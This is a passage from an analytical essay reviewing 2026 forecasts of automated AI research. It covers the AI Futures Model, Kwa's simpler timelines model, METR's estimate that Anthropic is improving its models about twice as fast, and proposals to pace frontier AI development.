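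In the model, research taste determines how much a company learns from each experiment. Faster coding lets researchers start experiments sooner, but they soon run out of chips. Better taste lets them learn more from the same chips, so the third stage depends mostly on taste.

Three estimates determine whether better taste can keep research accelerating: how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Together they imply how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes compared with the previous doubling. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last in *AI 2027*'s forecast, and takes about 1.2 times as long in the new model's central case.

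If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in total with a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years with a ratio of 1.2. Better coding and growth in computing power would shorten both times. The doublings speed up in 38% of the model's simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

Most of the change in the ratio comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than a guess, but research taste may be slower to train than the abilities those measures cover, because feedback on it is slow and expensive.

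The link between coding and research taste also relies on judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo called it a "reasonable guess" that research taste would be improving significantly by the time AI agents sped up coding tenfold. With his settings, the model reaches the tenfold speedup in May 2030, when AI has the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company.

Broad ability comes after all of this. The model's milestone for it is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete measure, the forecasters used the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which counts jobs rather than wages and leaves out physical work. They called the model's conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". So the model doesn't need the inclusion assumption, but it has little support for the reverse claim that AI that excels at research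 will come to excel at everything else.

### Why full coding automation moved later

With Eli Lifland's central estimates, one of the models behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and in September 2028 if it wasn't. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference as follows.

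| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for only about seven months of the five years. The largest change corrected how the old model estimated AI's speed-up of research. That model implicitly assumed that software doesn't become harder to improve, so AI that doubled the pace of research would keep it doubled forever. It also contained a programming error that overstated AI's early contribution.

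Lifland's own median moved less, from 2030 to mid-2032, partly because he had already allowed for unknown mistakes in the earlier model. Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late. He thought AI might lack two general abilities, learning continuously on the job and learning from little data, but doubted that either was necessary for AI research to accelerate dramatically. If he is right, AI could automate much of AI research while still unable to do many ordinary jobs that depend on those abilities.

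### A model without research taste

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and changing just one, which controls whether longer time horizons become easier to reach, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, appeared in February 2026 and has eight parameters. Its central equation is roughly:

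research output = (human labour / (1 − *f*))^α × compute^ζ

Here *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, people can give each remaining one ten times as much attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter.

A rough calculation with the midpoints of Kwa's ranges comes close to his date:

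1. In January 2026, AI could do about 37.5% of the tasks.
2. Getting from there to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute.
3. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (5 from software × 2.6 from chips), so this takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031.

Kwa's simulations, which also include acceleration from AI and a later slowdown in chip growth, gave a median of 2032.

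Kwa regarded early research taste as an extension of the planning involved in coding, so the model doesn't treat it as a separate skill. The model therefore omits a possible delay between AI that can write all the code and AI that can decide what to work on. It also leaves out the superhuman taste that might come later and the extra acceleration it could bring, so Kwa offered the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast superintelligence follows.

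The second omission could have a very large effect. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of tasks multiplies research output by only about 2.6 if the number of chips stays the same, because α is about 0.21. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a later version of the AI Futures Model, in which Lifland estimated that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but improving AI's taste from median to top level might speed up research more than automating nearly all tasks.

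The remaining 1%, like Aschenbrenner's last tenth of the job, could turn out to be research taste. Kwa suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. His own model supports this prediction only if taste improves along with everything else.

### Revisions during 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

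In August, Lifland explained some of the earlier reasoning in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. The takeoff forecast had helped the writers decide how far apart to place automated coding, automated research and superintelligence. But they finished the forecasts late, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts mostly explained their reasoning after the fact.

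The date was based largely on Kokotajlo's intuition. Lifland described the reasoning as being that AI already seemed very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", meaning work that takes many steps over a long time, so developers mainly had to train that. This is closer to an argument from general ability than the story suggests, since much skilled office work also needs long-horizon agency. But AI trained this way could do AI research only if it already had the necessary research taste or acquired it from the same training.

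Later that month, the forecasters stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They switched to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

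The starting point was very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2. The study's figure was probably too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo was encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates, but Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing beliefs.

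The August update also mentioned a rare attempt to measure research taste. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research indicated that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on a set of research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves after seeing the group's work. These results are more direct evidence about research taste than any coding result, but the hardest research judgments often can't be checked for months.

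### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The forecasters changed their minds much more in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR had spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) outlines the method. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

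Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's central estimate of about 2 applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

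METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The guess about AI's share is much harder to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, telling METR that this was to avoid helping competitors.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI had sped up the researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated by how much:

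1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today might be about tenfold.

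Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12. But the calculation is sensitive to its starting assumptions. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms and computing power previously contributed equally, the second step gives only about a threefold increase in labour.

In Kwa's model, a tenfold increase in labour corresponds to AI doing 90% of research tasks, which would happen around the start of 2029 based on the midpoints of his ranges. Anthropic would therefore be about two years ahead of that forecast. Mowshowitz thought the acceleration had been obvious, although the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

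### New dates from a measure of speed

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This estimate would put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August the same group had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

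All of the update's authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

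| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulations from the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than the number of rows suggests. The first also relies on a model that had just failed badly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of it had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The authors investigated why but reached no firm conclusion.

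The larger problem is that the update uses evidence about speed to predict ability. In the typical simulation that matched the acceleration, AI's research taste equalled a median researcher's by September 2026. That result comes from the model's assumptions about how coding and taste combine to produce a given speed, not from anything METR measured. If excellent engineering accounts for most of the acceleration, AI's taste could be much worse than the model implies, and the superhuman researcher could arrive later than forecast.

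Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method and the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment both suggest weaker taste. But those tests used public models, and Anthropic's researchers also have unreleased ones. The update is therefore good evidence that the speed-up assumption is already partly true at one company, but much weaker evidence about when AI can do the entire job.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the company's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November,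 Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

### Three texts that name AI research directly

Forecasters weren't the only people writing about automated AI research in 2026. In Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind consider how AI might progress from human-level AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four pathways, which could operate together:

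- running and training AGI with more computing power
- finding a new kind of AI
- combining many AI systems into a collective
- recursive improvement, in which AI helps to produce better AI

Only the last pathway requires AI to contribute to AI research. Genewein and colleagues write that *if* AI can speed up AI research, the results allow more and better AI systems, which may speed it up further. They say the effect would arguably be largest if AI could do all of the research, but they also count smaller contributions, such as creating training data for the next model. They treat research ability as a matter of degree and don't infer it from the arrival of AGI.

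Genewein and colleagues also describe a version of broad automation that doesn't need better frontier models. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Companies could then use AI with today's abilities on an enormous scale, but people would still have to do any work it couldn't, possibly including AI research.

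In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request doesn't depend on whether AI can do most other jobs. The signatories work close to the research, so their concern is informative, but the letter doesn't measure what AI can do.

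Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes rules to address the same concern. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to that use, so a model that was excellent at legal work but couldn't do AI research could be put to work immediately. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

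### More explicit, but with a new gap

Forecasters now state the assumption far more clearly than Bostrom did in 2014, when his simplest equation left it implicit. The AI Futures Model has separate estimates for coding and research taste, and anyone who disagrees with them can change them and see how the forecast dates shift. The three texts by people at AI companies refer directly to AI research, and none of these arguments depends on AI doing most paid work first.

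The evidence has also changed, from Bostrom's thought experiments and trends in computer hardware to the data forecasters have in 2026 from companies that use AI in their own research every day. But nearly all of that data is about coding and speed. Kwa treats research taste as part of engineering, and the November update infers it from the pace of progress. P-Zero's preliminary tests come closest to measuring taste directly, but they cover only tasks with checkable answers.
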